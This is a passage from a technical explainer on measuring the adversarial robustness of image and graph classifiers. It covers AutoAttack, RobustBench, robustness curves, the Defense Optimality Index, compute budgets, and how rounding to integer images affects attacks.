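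The researchers tested seven popular defences with adaptive attacks and compared them with an undefended graph convolutional network, a standard type of graph neural network. Measured robustness was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under ordinary ones. In attacks on the whole test set, almost half the defences did worse than the undefended network. The undefended network's score gave a baseline at each Δ, which would also show if a Δ was too small to test anything.

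Accuracy keeps falling as the attacker changes more edges, so they also needed an upper limit on Δ. They set it at the point where a simple classifier that ignores all edges becomes more accurate than the graph network, since beyond that the defender would do better to discard the altered graph. Image classifiers have no equivalent limit, because they have nothing to classify without the pixels.

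A limit on the total number of changed edges does little to restrict the changes at any one node. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, note that a limit of 5% of the 5,278 edges in the Cora dataset allows 263 changes, which the attacker may distribute freely. Some researchers therefore add a limit for each node. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) defines robustness with a total limit and separate limits for individual nodes. *EvA* (2025) describes a rule that no node's degree may grow by more than a set fraction, such as half, so a node with ten neighbours could gain at most five.

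Another proposal requires the attacker to preserve the graph's degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. But an attacker can keep swapping the endpoints of pairs of edges until the whole graph is different, without changing any node's degree. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* omits this rule, and its appendix cites the rule's negligible effect on attacks as one reason.

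People cannot easily tell by looking at an altered graph whether a node still belongs to its class, so Gosch and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, and a node had on average about three edges to its own class and one to the other. Because the researchers had set the probabilities used to generate the graphs, they could calculate any node's most likely class before and after a change. They added edges from each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often its most likely class changed.

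| Edges added | Class changed, weak features | Class changed, strong features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.1% |
| As many as the node already had | 55.4% | 9.0% |
| Two more than it already had | 99.4% | 24.8% |

The two classes' average features were one standard deviation apart in the middle column and four apart in the last. When a node's own features reveal little about its class, its edges supply most of the evidence, and a few new ones can outweigh the rest. With weak features, even a limit of two edges let the attacker change the correct answer for a quarter of the nodes.

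Some of the robustness measured in the usual way therefore comes from models keeping the same prediction after the right answer has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. When the features were weak and the limit equalled the node's degree, it accounted for 30.3% of a standard graph network's measured robustness under a weak attack and 11.4% under a stronger one. Excluding over-robustness did not change the models' robustness ranking under strong attacks, but it could change the ranking significantly under weak ones.

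## How verdicts depend on the budget chosen

A robustness score applies to one perturbation budget ε and depends on how much computation the tester used to search for adversarial examples. Changing either can reverse the ranking of two defences.

### The robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. Write d(x) for the size of the smallest change that makes a model mislabel image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets the unaltered image wrong. For a test set of N images, the curve is

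$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } d(x)>\varepsilon}{N}$$

When the attacker's limit ε is 0, robust accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay level, because an attacker with a larger limit can still make every smaller change.

Suppose two models, A and B, both label five unaltered test images correctly. The table gives the smallest successful change to each image under the ℓ∞ norm, in steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

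| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Counting the images whose smallest change exceeds ε gives four points on each curve:

| | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 9 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

A tester who uses the common limit of 8/255 will prefer model A, and one who uses 12/255 will prefer model B, though both have measured correctly. The models tie on the other standard measure of robustness, the average smallest change, which is 10 steps for each.

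Real curves cross too, most obviously when one of the models has no defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. None matched the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier therefore leads at ε = 0, but such classifiers usually lose almost all their accuracy by ε = 8/255, where the adversarially trained networks are ahead.

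### Checking an attack by varying ε

Testers measure the curve of accuracy against budget by running attacks. These may miss adversarial examples, so the measured accuracy can be higher than the true accuracy. Athalye and colleagues describe two checks based on the known shape of the true curve.

Evaluators can check an attack by testing whether it succeeds more often as ε grows. Suppose it fools a model on 40% of images at 4/255 but only 35% at 8/255. Any adversarial example found at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so on at least 5% of the images the attack at 8/255 missed an example that exists. This shows that the attack searches the larger space less effectively.

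A measured curve that stays level over a large increase in ε is also suspicious. One possible cause is that the attack's step size is too small. An attack that starts from the original image and takes ten steps of 0.5/255 can change each pixel value by at most 5/255, so raising ε from 8/255 to 32/255 has no effect on it. A short level stretch can be genuine, as it is for model A up to 8/255.

The other check removes the limit. Every useful classifier then has a robust accuracy of zero, so attacks should succeed on every image. If an attack fails on some images, it has missed adversarial examples that certainly exist. The claim of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, which Mądry and colleagues criticised, fails this check.

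*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, reports that iterative attacks failed to bring a ResNet-20 network's accuracy to zero even with ε at 255/255, which permits any image. One of them, MIM, left one version of the network with 16% accuracy. A one-step attack did reach zero for one version. The researchers blamed masked gradients, which appeared when the attacks used cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers. They then focused on improving a single attack, because running several that share a weakness adds little.

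An attack can pass both checks and still be too weak. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the accuracy curve for a one-step attack might fall smoothly to zero and still be ten points higher at 8/255 than the curve for 20 steps of PGD.

Testers can also plot the loss around a few images to see whether a gradient-based search could succeed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a randomised defence and found a spiky surface with many local minima, where a search can get stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained. This plot and one other existing test would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

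### AutoAttack

The usual standard test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes, using the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same search with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
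4. The black-box Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The tester doesn't have to choose a step size, so they can't accidentally weaken the test by choosing a poor one.

The second loss deals with a common cause of masked gradients. A network's raw scores for the classes, before it turns them into probabilities, are called logits. If a network gives three classes the logits 1,000, 600 and 200, the probability of the second class is so small that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to zero. The cross-entropy loss is then zero as well, and so is its gradient. The alternative loss divides one difference between logits by another:

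$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the first class is the true one, the loss in this example is −(1,000 − 600)/(1,000 − 200), or −0.5. A network with logits of 10, 6 and 2 has the same loss, so a developer cannot hide the gradient by scaling up the logits.

AutoAttack's developers used it to retest published defences. Mądry and colleagues' method scored 44.04%, down from a reported 47.04%, and one other defence stayed within 0.03 points of its reported score. But another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and a fourth fell from 32.32% to 0.28%. The defence with the reported 66.9% had appeared almost 20 points better than Mądry and colleagues' method but was 17 points worse under AutoAttack.

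### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, describe a public ranking that applies AutoAttack to defended networks. The attacker knows the whole model, and ε is fixed for each dataset and norm. To enter, a classifier must meet three conditions:

- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** A classifier that rounds its inputs, for example, can have a zero gradient almost everywhere. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
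- **It makes no random choices when classifying.** Randomness makes standard attacks much less effective and blurs the definition of robust accuracy.
- **It does not solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Calculating gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These conditions correspond closely to the three causes of useless gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which violate the conditions often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. Testing these defences properly takes an adaptive attack designed for each one, which a standard procedure can't supply, so a defence's absence from RobustBench is not evidence that it is weak. Croce and colleagues accept that the conditions may bias the ranking, and they plan to lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded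 defences appear.

AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some classifiers that satisfy the rules. Croce and colleagues flag a result as unreliable if Square Attack finds many adversarial examples that the white-box attacks missed. This happened with a network from Xiao and colleagues, who developed k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack measured its accuracy at 18.50%, but repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced that to 7.40%. RobustBench also accepts results from outside researchers' adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy found.

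The table shows the leaders as Bunzel recorded them in July 2026, beside the best ordinary classifier for each dataset. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Networks ranked | Leader, under AutoAttack | Leader, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
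| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after training. It measures the average of each internal feature over the training images, then suppresses small deviations from that average. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the method raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so there may be stronger networks that nobody has submitted.

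### How rankings change with ε

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested how much the ranking of defended networks depends on the chosen ε. They ran AutoAttack on 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet at ten values of ε, and ranked the networks at each value. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places over the tested range. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

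These shifts cover the whole range of ε, including very small and very large values, where many networks have similar scores and a small difference can move a network several places in the ranking. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose order under ℓ∞ reversed beyond the standard ε, so most of the reordering under that norm probably happens at smaller values, where ordinary accuracy still strongly influences the ranking. A developer who expects attackers to slightly exceed the standard limit therefore has less reason to distrust an ℓ∞ ranking than the headline figures suggest.

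### The attack frontier

Drawing a curve with AutoAttack means running it again at every ε. Scionis and colleagues instead used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful change to each image. One run gives a distance for every image, and counting the distances above each ε gives the whole curve.

Different attacks do well on different images, so the researchers kept the best result for each image. If d_a(x) is the smallest change that attack a finds for image x, and 𝒜 is the pool of attacks, the attack frontier is

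$$d^*(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} d_a(x)$$

Suppose one attack needs changes of 5 and 9 steps for two images, and another needs 8 and 6. Each attack averages 7. The frontier takes the smaller change for each image, 5 and 6, and averages 5.5. It is only an upper bound on the true distances, because every attack in the pool may have missed a smaller change.

Running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, so the researchers built smaller combinations with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image. At each stage, their program chose the extra passes that brought the combination closest to the frontier for the compute they used. The researchers selected the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 passes, the combination came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 networks under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

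The comparison slightly favours the new method, because AutoAttack doesn't search for the smallest change and its curve was assembled from ten points. At the standard ε under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Under ℓ2, the new combination reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did.

AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image under ℓ∞, depending on which of the 13 test networks it attacked. It stops working on an image once it has fooled the model, so stronger defences take more computation to test.

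### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary model that combines the best results of all the defences in the pool. For each image, this defence frontier takes the largest distance that any defence ℱ in the pool achieves:

$$d_{\text{def}}(x)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} d^*(x;f)$$

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a defence's robustness curve by the area under the frontier's curve:

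$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

The upper limit, ε_def, is the point where even the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. In practice, the researchers calculate the distances with their 12,000-pass combination of attacks.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average smallest change that fools the model, because an image that withstands changes of up to 9 steps raises the curve over those 9 steps. The DOI is therefore a ratio of two averages. For the invented models A and B, the frontier's distances are 9, 9, 12, 14 and 16, which average 12. Each model's own distances average 10, so each has a DOI of 10/12, or 83%.

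With real networks, the index can change which one ranks first. The ImageNet network with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 (53.9%) ranked fourth by DOI. On CIFAR-10, a network from Gowal and colleagues had the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, although two others beat it at 8/255, by 67.8% to 66.5%. That gap is 13 of the 1,000 test images, so the fixed-ε ranking was also fragile.

A single index still does not show where on the curve a defence is strong. Models A and B have the same DOI, but model B fails on two of the five images under changes of 5 steps or fewer, while model A withstands changes of up to 8 steps on all five. Model A is better for a user who expects only small changes. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

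The index also still depends on a choice of ε. It gives equal weight to every value from zero to ε_def, and a single image that one defence protects unusually well can extend that range. Part of a defence's score may come from resisting changes so large that the picture no longer shows the original object. In Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, about 7% of CIFAR-10 images had already become invalid at 8/255.

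A defence's DOI also depends on the other defences in the pool. If a new model withstood changes of up to 20 steps on all five invented images, the DOI of A and B would drop from 83% to 50%, although neither had changed. To limit this, the researchers have published a fixed pool for comparisons. But their attacks all rely on gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could get an undeservedly high DOI.

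### Whether a slow attack refutes a defence

A compute budget limits the number of steps or model evaluations that an attack may use. Athalye and colleagues set no fixed limit. They ran each attack until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps, and judged the defence by the final result. When they replaced a defence's troublesome step with an approximation, each gradient was slightly wrong, so the search often needed more steps, but they still counted the defence as broken.

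Robust accuracy, by definition, doesn't account for the attacker's effort. It depends on whether an adversarial example exists within ε, so one that takes 10,000 steps to find counts the same as one that takes ten. A defence that only slows the search therefore doesn't raise robust accuracy. So Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-winners-take-all refuted the defence's claimed robustness even though the attack was very slow.

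Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, argue for counting the resources an attacker uses. They split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the rule for choosing pixels and the search method, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They compared these attacks on seven datasets, under threat models that combine the size of the change with the computing time used.

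They argue that researchers have largely overlooked how much the computation per step varies between attacks. PGD needs the gradient of one number, the loss. Attacks such as DeepFool need the full Jacobian, a table of how every input value affects every class score. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 1,000 classes, the table has about 150 million entries, 1,000 times as many as a single gradient. Two attacks with equal numbers of steps can therefore need very different amounts of computation.

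Sheatsley and colleagues found that the best attack depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and whether the network was adversarially trained. Their results support reporting the resources an attack needs and choosing attacks to suit the threat model. Ranking attacks by efficiency is different from determining whether any adversarial example exists, so these results do not conflict with Athalye and colleagues' approach.

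A defender may still claim robustness only against attackers with limited computing. This is reasonable if, for instance, the attacker has to produce each adversarial example in a fraction of a second. But the threat model has to state the limit, and the claim can fail without any improvement in hardware, because the best known attack gives only an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs. Gao and colleagues, for example, broke random resizing and padding with less than 1% of the computation that the original attack had used.

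### When the tester runs short of computing

Testers often stop an attack early because they lack the resources to continue. An attacker isn't bound by the testers' limits, so the accuracy they measure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true figure may be much lower.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how misleading a short test can be. They took 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use, and trained a simple classifier on top of each one without changing the encoder, using 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked 994 images with PGD at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, first with 10 steps and later with 200. The survival rate is the share of initially correct images that are still classified correctly after the attack.

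The permitted change to the input was the same in every test, but ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had a survival rate of 60.1% after 10 attack steps and 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 percentage points over the same increase in steps. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points, so the 10-step test had overestimated their robustness.

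The longer attack raised the total computing time on a graphics processor from 2.15 to 41.03 hours, which is still less than four seconds for each of the roughly 39,000 combinations of encoder and image. An attacker interested in one image and one model would hardly notice the extra time, but a tester comparing hundreds of models might not have time to run the longer attack on all of them.

### Drift as a warning sign

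Huang and colleagues looked for information in the 10-step test that would predict which encoders collapse later. For each image they recorded four quantities:

- M, the true class's lead over its closest rival on the unaltered image.
- L, the largest fall in that lead that the gradient at the unaltered image predicts within the limit. Under ℓ2, it is ε times the length of the gradient.
- D₁, the actual fall after one step of full size.
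- D_k, the largest fall after a k-step attack, or D₁ if that is larger.

Drift is the extra damage that the longer search does beyond the single step, measured in units of L:

$$\text{drift}_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}$$

Dividing by L makes encoders comparable even if their scores are on different scales. The remaining lead, in the same units, is

$$\frac{M-D_k}{L}=\frac{M}{L}+\frac{L-D_1}{L}-1-\text{drift}_k$$

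An image survives as long as this is positive. On the right-hand side, only the drift changes when the attack gets more steps.

Suppose the true class leads by M = 6, the gradient predicts that the lead will fall by L = 4, and a single step lowers it by D₁ = 3. If ten steps lower it by 5, the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 and the remaining lead is (6 − 5)/4 = 0.25, so the image is still classified correctly. If 200 steps lower it by 7, the drift is 1 and the remaining lead is −0.25, so the attack succeeds. High drift after ten steps suggests that the search was still lowering the lead in ways the first gradient had not predicted, and that more steps may lower it further.

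The researchers compared each encoder's median drift after 10 steps with its drop in survival between 10 and 200 steps. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.811. The correlation between the 10-step survival rate and the same drop was −0.006, so a high score in the short test did not predict whether the score would last.

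Drift can help a tester decide which encoders to attack when computing is limited. If the tester can run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Choosing those with the highest survival rates finds 5, about as many as picking at random.

The correlation also held for 11 encoders kept back for checking (0.882) and under the ℓ∞ norm (0.819). But many of the 42 encoders belong to the same few families and may behave alike. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% interval for the main correlation ran from 0.423 to 0.945.

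The study provides little evidence about defended networks. Its main pool consisted of ordinary encoders, and the researchers chose a small ε so that many images would survive the short attack. This ε is one twelfth of the ℓ2 limit that Scionis and colleagues use as the standard for ImageNet. In a separate comparison, four adversarially robust encoders did no worse after 200 attack steps than after 10, probably because such small changes posed little threat to them.

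Other measurements taken during an attack have been less informative. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The loss rose and the gradient changed direction in similar ways across adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished these networks better. Huang and colleagues likewise use drift only to select encoders for the longer attack, then compare those encoders by their results after 200 steps.

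## Rounding attacks to valid integer images

An adversarial image can stay within the perturbation budget and still be impossible to save exactly in an ordinary image file. These files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and an image with only such values is called an integer image. Most attacks treat pixel values as real numbers, so they may return a value such as 100.38. Saving the image rounds this to 100, and the classifier may then label the image correctly again. Researchers call this the discretisation problem.

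### From file to network and back

An image classifier usually has two parts: a network, and a normaliser that converts the stored values to the network's own scale. Many normalisers simply divide by 255. Gradient-based attacks often work on the network alone and leave the normaliser out. For one pixel value, the whole path may look like this:

1. The file stores the value 100.
2. The normaliser divides it by 255, which gives 0.39216.
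3. The attack adds 0.0015. The value is now 0.39366, and the network mislabels the picture.
4. To save the picture, the attacker multiplies by 255, gets 100.38 and rounds to 100.
5. The classifier loads the file and divides by 255. The value is 0.39216 again, as if there had been no attack.

Rounding can enlarge a change as well as erase it. If the attack had added 0.0025, step 4 would have given 100.64, which rounds to 101. The saved change would then be 0.0039, more than 50% larger than the attacker intended.

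The threat model determines whether a test should require integer images. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) argue in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that it usually should. An attacker with the weights can feed any numbers to a private copy of the network, but to fool a social network's photo-tagging classifier, the attacker has to upload a file that the site can read. Of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences in 2019, 88% proposed attacks whose output was not a digital image.

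The organisers of a 2017 competition on attacks and defences let attackers choose real-valued inputs, and suggested that someone might upload a PNG file designed to be read incorrectly. Bonnet and colleagues reply that this would be an attack on the image-loading software, and that an attacker who could inject any number would have no reason to stay between 0 and 1. Some classifiers also resize a picture before passing it to the network, which produces non-integer pixel values, but this gives the attacker no extra freedom because the resizing happens after the upload.

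Feeding real numbers to the network also requires knowledge of the normaliser. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) found that normalisers vary even between copies of the same classifier, Inception-v3. One divides by 255 and subtracts 0.5, while another divides by 255, doubles the result and subtracts 1. Several attacks described as black-box, including ZOO, used the target's normaliser, so they relied on more knowledge than their threat model allowed.

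### How much rounding can erase

Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most half a level, which is 1/510 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack changes every value of an integer image by less than that, the saved file is identical to the original. For an image with n values, such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of almost

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{510}$$

The typical rounding error is somewhat smaller. If the errors are spread uniformly between minus half a level and plus half a level, their average square is 1/12 of a squared level, and the error over the whole image has an ℓ2 norm of about

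$$\frac{1}{255}\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}}$$

| Image | Values | Largest ℓ2 change that rounding can erase | Typical ℓ2 rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 1.02 | 0.59 |

The assumption of uniform errors works well only when the attack moves most values by more than about one level. For smaller changes, most values round back to their originals, and the rounding error is the lost perturbation. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that rounding shortens a random perturbation of a 299 by 299 colour image, on average, if the mean squared change per value is below 0.08 (in squared levels). This corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 0.57.

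Well below that point, rounding removes almost all of the perturbation. A random perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 changes each value by about 0.15 levels. If the changes follow a normal distribution, only about 190 of the 268,203 values change by the half level needed to round to a different whole number.

Rounding affects the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack behind the panda example, even more abruptly because the method changes every value by the same amount. If that amount is below half a level, rounding cancels the attack. If it is between half a level and one level, rounding enlarges every change to a full level.

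### Whole levels within a budget

In an integer image, pixel values can change only by whole levels, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change each value by at most 255ε levels, rounded down.

| Stated ε | 255ε | Whole levels permitted | Choices for each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 7.905 | 7 | 15 |
| 8/255 (about 0.0314) | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 76 | 153 |

For real-valued attacks on CIFAR-10, limits of 0.031 and 8/255 are nearly the same, and researchers often treat them as equal. For integer images, the largest allowed change is one eighth smaller under 0.031, because each pixel value can change by at most 7 rather than 8.

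The difference can also lead a tester to break the limit by accident. An attack limited to 0.031 will change many values by the full amount, which is 7.905 levels. Rounding to the nearest level makes this 8 levels, or 0.0314, which is more than the attack is allowed. The tester has to reduce such changes to 7 levels. This does not happen with a limit of exactly 8/255, because a change of at most 8 levels is still at most 8 after rounding.

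Attacks at such a limit also lose less to rounding. *GreedyPixel* (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack and found that 70.43% of the changes under the ℓ∞ norm were exactly +ε or −ε. If ε is a whole number of levels, those changes need no rounding.

### Rounding and greedy repair

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, named the problem and gave a simple way to handle it. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It first searches over real numbers, then rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole-number level. If the rounded image no longer gets the chosen label, the attack tries changing one pixel value at a time by whole levels until it does.

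In an invented example, a picture has four pixel values, and the true class leads the wrong class by 4 points. Raising each value by one level would cut the lead by 3, 2, 2 and 1 points respectively.

| Stage | Changes, in levels | Lead of the true class | ℓ2 norm, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Real-valued attack | 0.69, 0.46, 0.46, 0.23 | −0.14 | 0.98 |
| After rounding | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
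| After one repair | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1.41 |

The real-valued attack changes all four values and stops just past the point where the label flips. Rounding removes three of the four changes, and the true class scores highest again. Raising the second value by one level restores the attack but makes the perturbation somewhat larger.

Carlini and Wagner report that this greedy search never failed for any of their attacks, and they counted successes only after rounding. They wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade the quality" of an adversarial example. This is reasonable for MNIST, where their ℓ2 attack changed a digit by 3.47 on average when it aimed for a random wrong label, more than a hundred times the typical rounding error. Earlier researchers had largely ignored rounding, which rarely mattered because the changes they used were large. For example, the fast gradient sign method at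 ε = 0.1 moves each value by 25.5 levels, so rounding by up to half a level makes little difference.

### Twenty attack tools before and after rounding

Duan and colleagues measured the effect of rounding images without repairing them afterwards. They reviewed 35 methods for finding adversarial examples and judged that the discretisation problem affected 29 of them. They then ran 20 open-source tools at their default settings and rechecked every adversarial example after rounding it to an integer image. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools and more than halved it for eight of them. The table shows some of the attacks; all but the last row used 100 ImageNet photographs.

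| Tool | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| DBA, which uses only the predicted label | 100% | 28% |
| NES-PGD, which estimates gradients from queries | 100% | 53% |
| GenAttack, a genetic algorithm | 100% | 91% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign method (MNIST) | 98.61% | 98.58% |

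The first two attacks search for the smallest change that works, so rounding can destroy the perturbations they produce. Rounding did not weaken the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, because that method changes each value of an integer image by whole levels, so the result is already an integer image.

That protection is easy to lose. Foolbox, a popular collection of attacks, ran the basic iterative method and then searched between the original and altered images for the point where the label changes, which produced fractional values again. With this search switched on, rounding made 90% of the successful attacks fail.

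### Why failed files do not mean a robust model

Duan and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet without its repair step, so the 10% figure does not by itself show that the classifier resists attacks from real image files. Carlini gave them a version with the step, but it worked only on MNIST. On that dataset, rounding had reduced the success of targeted attacks from 100% to 75%, and the greedy search restored it to 100% without larger perturbations.

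Other attacks on the same ImageNet classifier confirm that it had little robustness. In a second experiment, the attacker could change each value by up to 10 levels and had to produce a particular wrong label. After rounding, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 24% of the photographs, and the basic iterative method succeeded on 99%. Carlini and Wagner had already fooled Inception-v3 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level that any image file can store.

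Duan and colleagues also tried changing the tools' settings to reduce the losses. For the fast gradient sign method, replacing ε = 0.3 with 76/255 removed the gap. Setting the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack to produce more confident wrong answers pushed its images further past the decision boundary, so more of them survived rounding, although the perturbations were larger. For most of the other affected attacks, no setting helped. A tester can learn something about the tools from these results, but very little about the networks they attacked.

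### Choosing which way to round

Bonnet and colleagues found a more systematic remedy that works after any white-box attack. Each fractional change lies between two whole numbers, and the attacker may round it either way. With n values there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to try, so the method scores each value separately. If u is the change found by the attack, q the shift caused by rounding and g the slope of the true class's lead at that value, the method chooses the q that minimises

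$$(u+q)^2+\lambda g q$$

The first term is the squared size of the final change, and the second estimates how rounding affects the lead. At λ = 0, the method always rounds towards the original picture, which often erases the attack. At a very large λ, it always rounds in the direction that lowers the lead, which makes the change bigger. The method ranks the values by how much each lowers the lead relative to the distortion it adds, then searches for the smallest λ at which the rounded picture fools the classifier. On ImageNet pictures, this took one gradient calculation and at most 18 further runs of the network.

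In the four-value example, λ = 0 sets every change to zero. As λ grows, the first value rounds up to 1, which leaves a lead of 1. The second value then rounds up too, and the attack succeeds with the same result as greedy repair.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Against ResNet-18, an ordinary classifier, plain rounding greatly reduced the attacks' success rates, while the new method almost restored them. Against the larger ResNet-50, even the fast gradient sign method succeeded on over 90% of pictures with a root-mean-square change of half a level or less. In an integer image, a change that small can affect at most a quarter of the values.

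They also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The original attack was an ℓ2 version of PGD. The next table gives the root-mean-square change, in levels, for three pictures whose perturbations were among the most visible.

| Picture | Ordinary network, plain rounding | Ordinary network, chosen rounding | Adversarially trained network, plain rounding | Adversarially trained network, chosen rounding |
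|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23, fails | 0.32, succeeds | 7.16, fails | 6.91, succeeds |
| Baseball | 0.31, fails | 0.51, succeeds | 9.84, fails | 9.68, succeeds |
| Zebra | 0.33, fails | 0.42, succeeds | 9.09, succeeds | 8.79, succeeds |

Plain rounding stopped most of these attacks on both networks, so its success can't be used to tell which network is more robust. A more useful comparison is the size of the integer change that works, which is about 20 times as large for the adversarially trained network.

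Rounding stopped two attacks on that network even though their changes averaged more than 7 levels. Rounding shifts each pixel value by at most half a level, which is too little to erase changes that large. More likely, the attacks had stopped so close to the boundary between two labels that a slight change was enough to push the images back across it.

### Attacks that work with whole numbers

An attack can avoid rounding by searching only integer images. Duan and colleagues built one that needs only the classifier's probabilities. It tries random whole-level changes within the limit, keeps the best ones and uses them to narrow the range for the next round. With a limit of 10 levels, its untargeted attacks fooled Inception-v3 on 99% of ImageNet pictures and its targeted attacks on 96%. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from a public challenge, it succeeded on 10.5% of 200 digits,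 the same ones that the best white-box attack then known had broken.

*GreedyPixel* needs no gradients. It visits the pixels in a fixed order and tries all eight ways of moving the pixel's three colour values up or down by ε. If ε is a whole number of levels, every image it tries has integer values.

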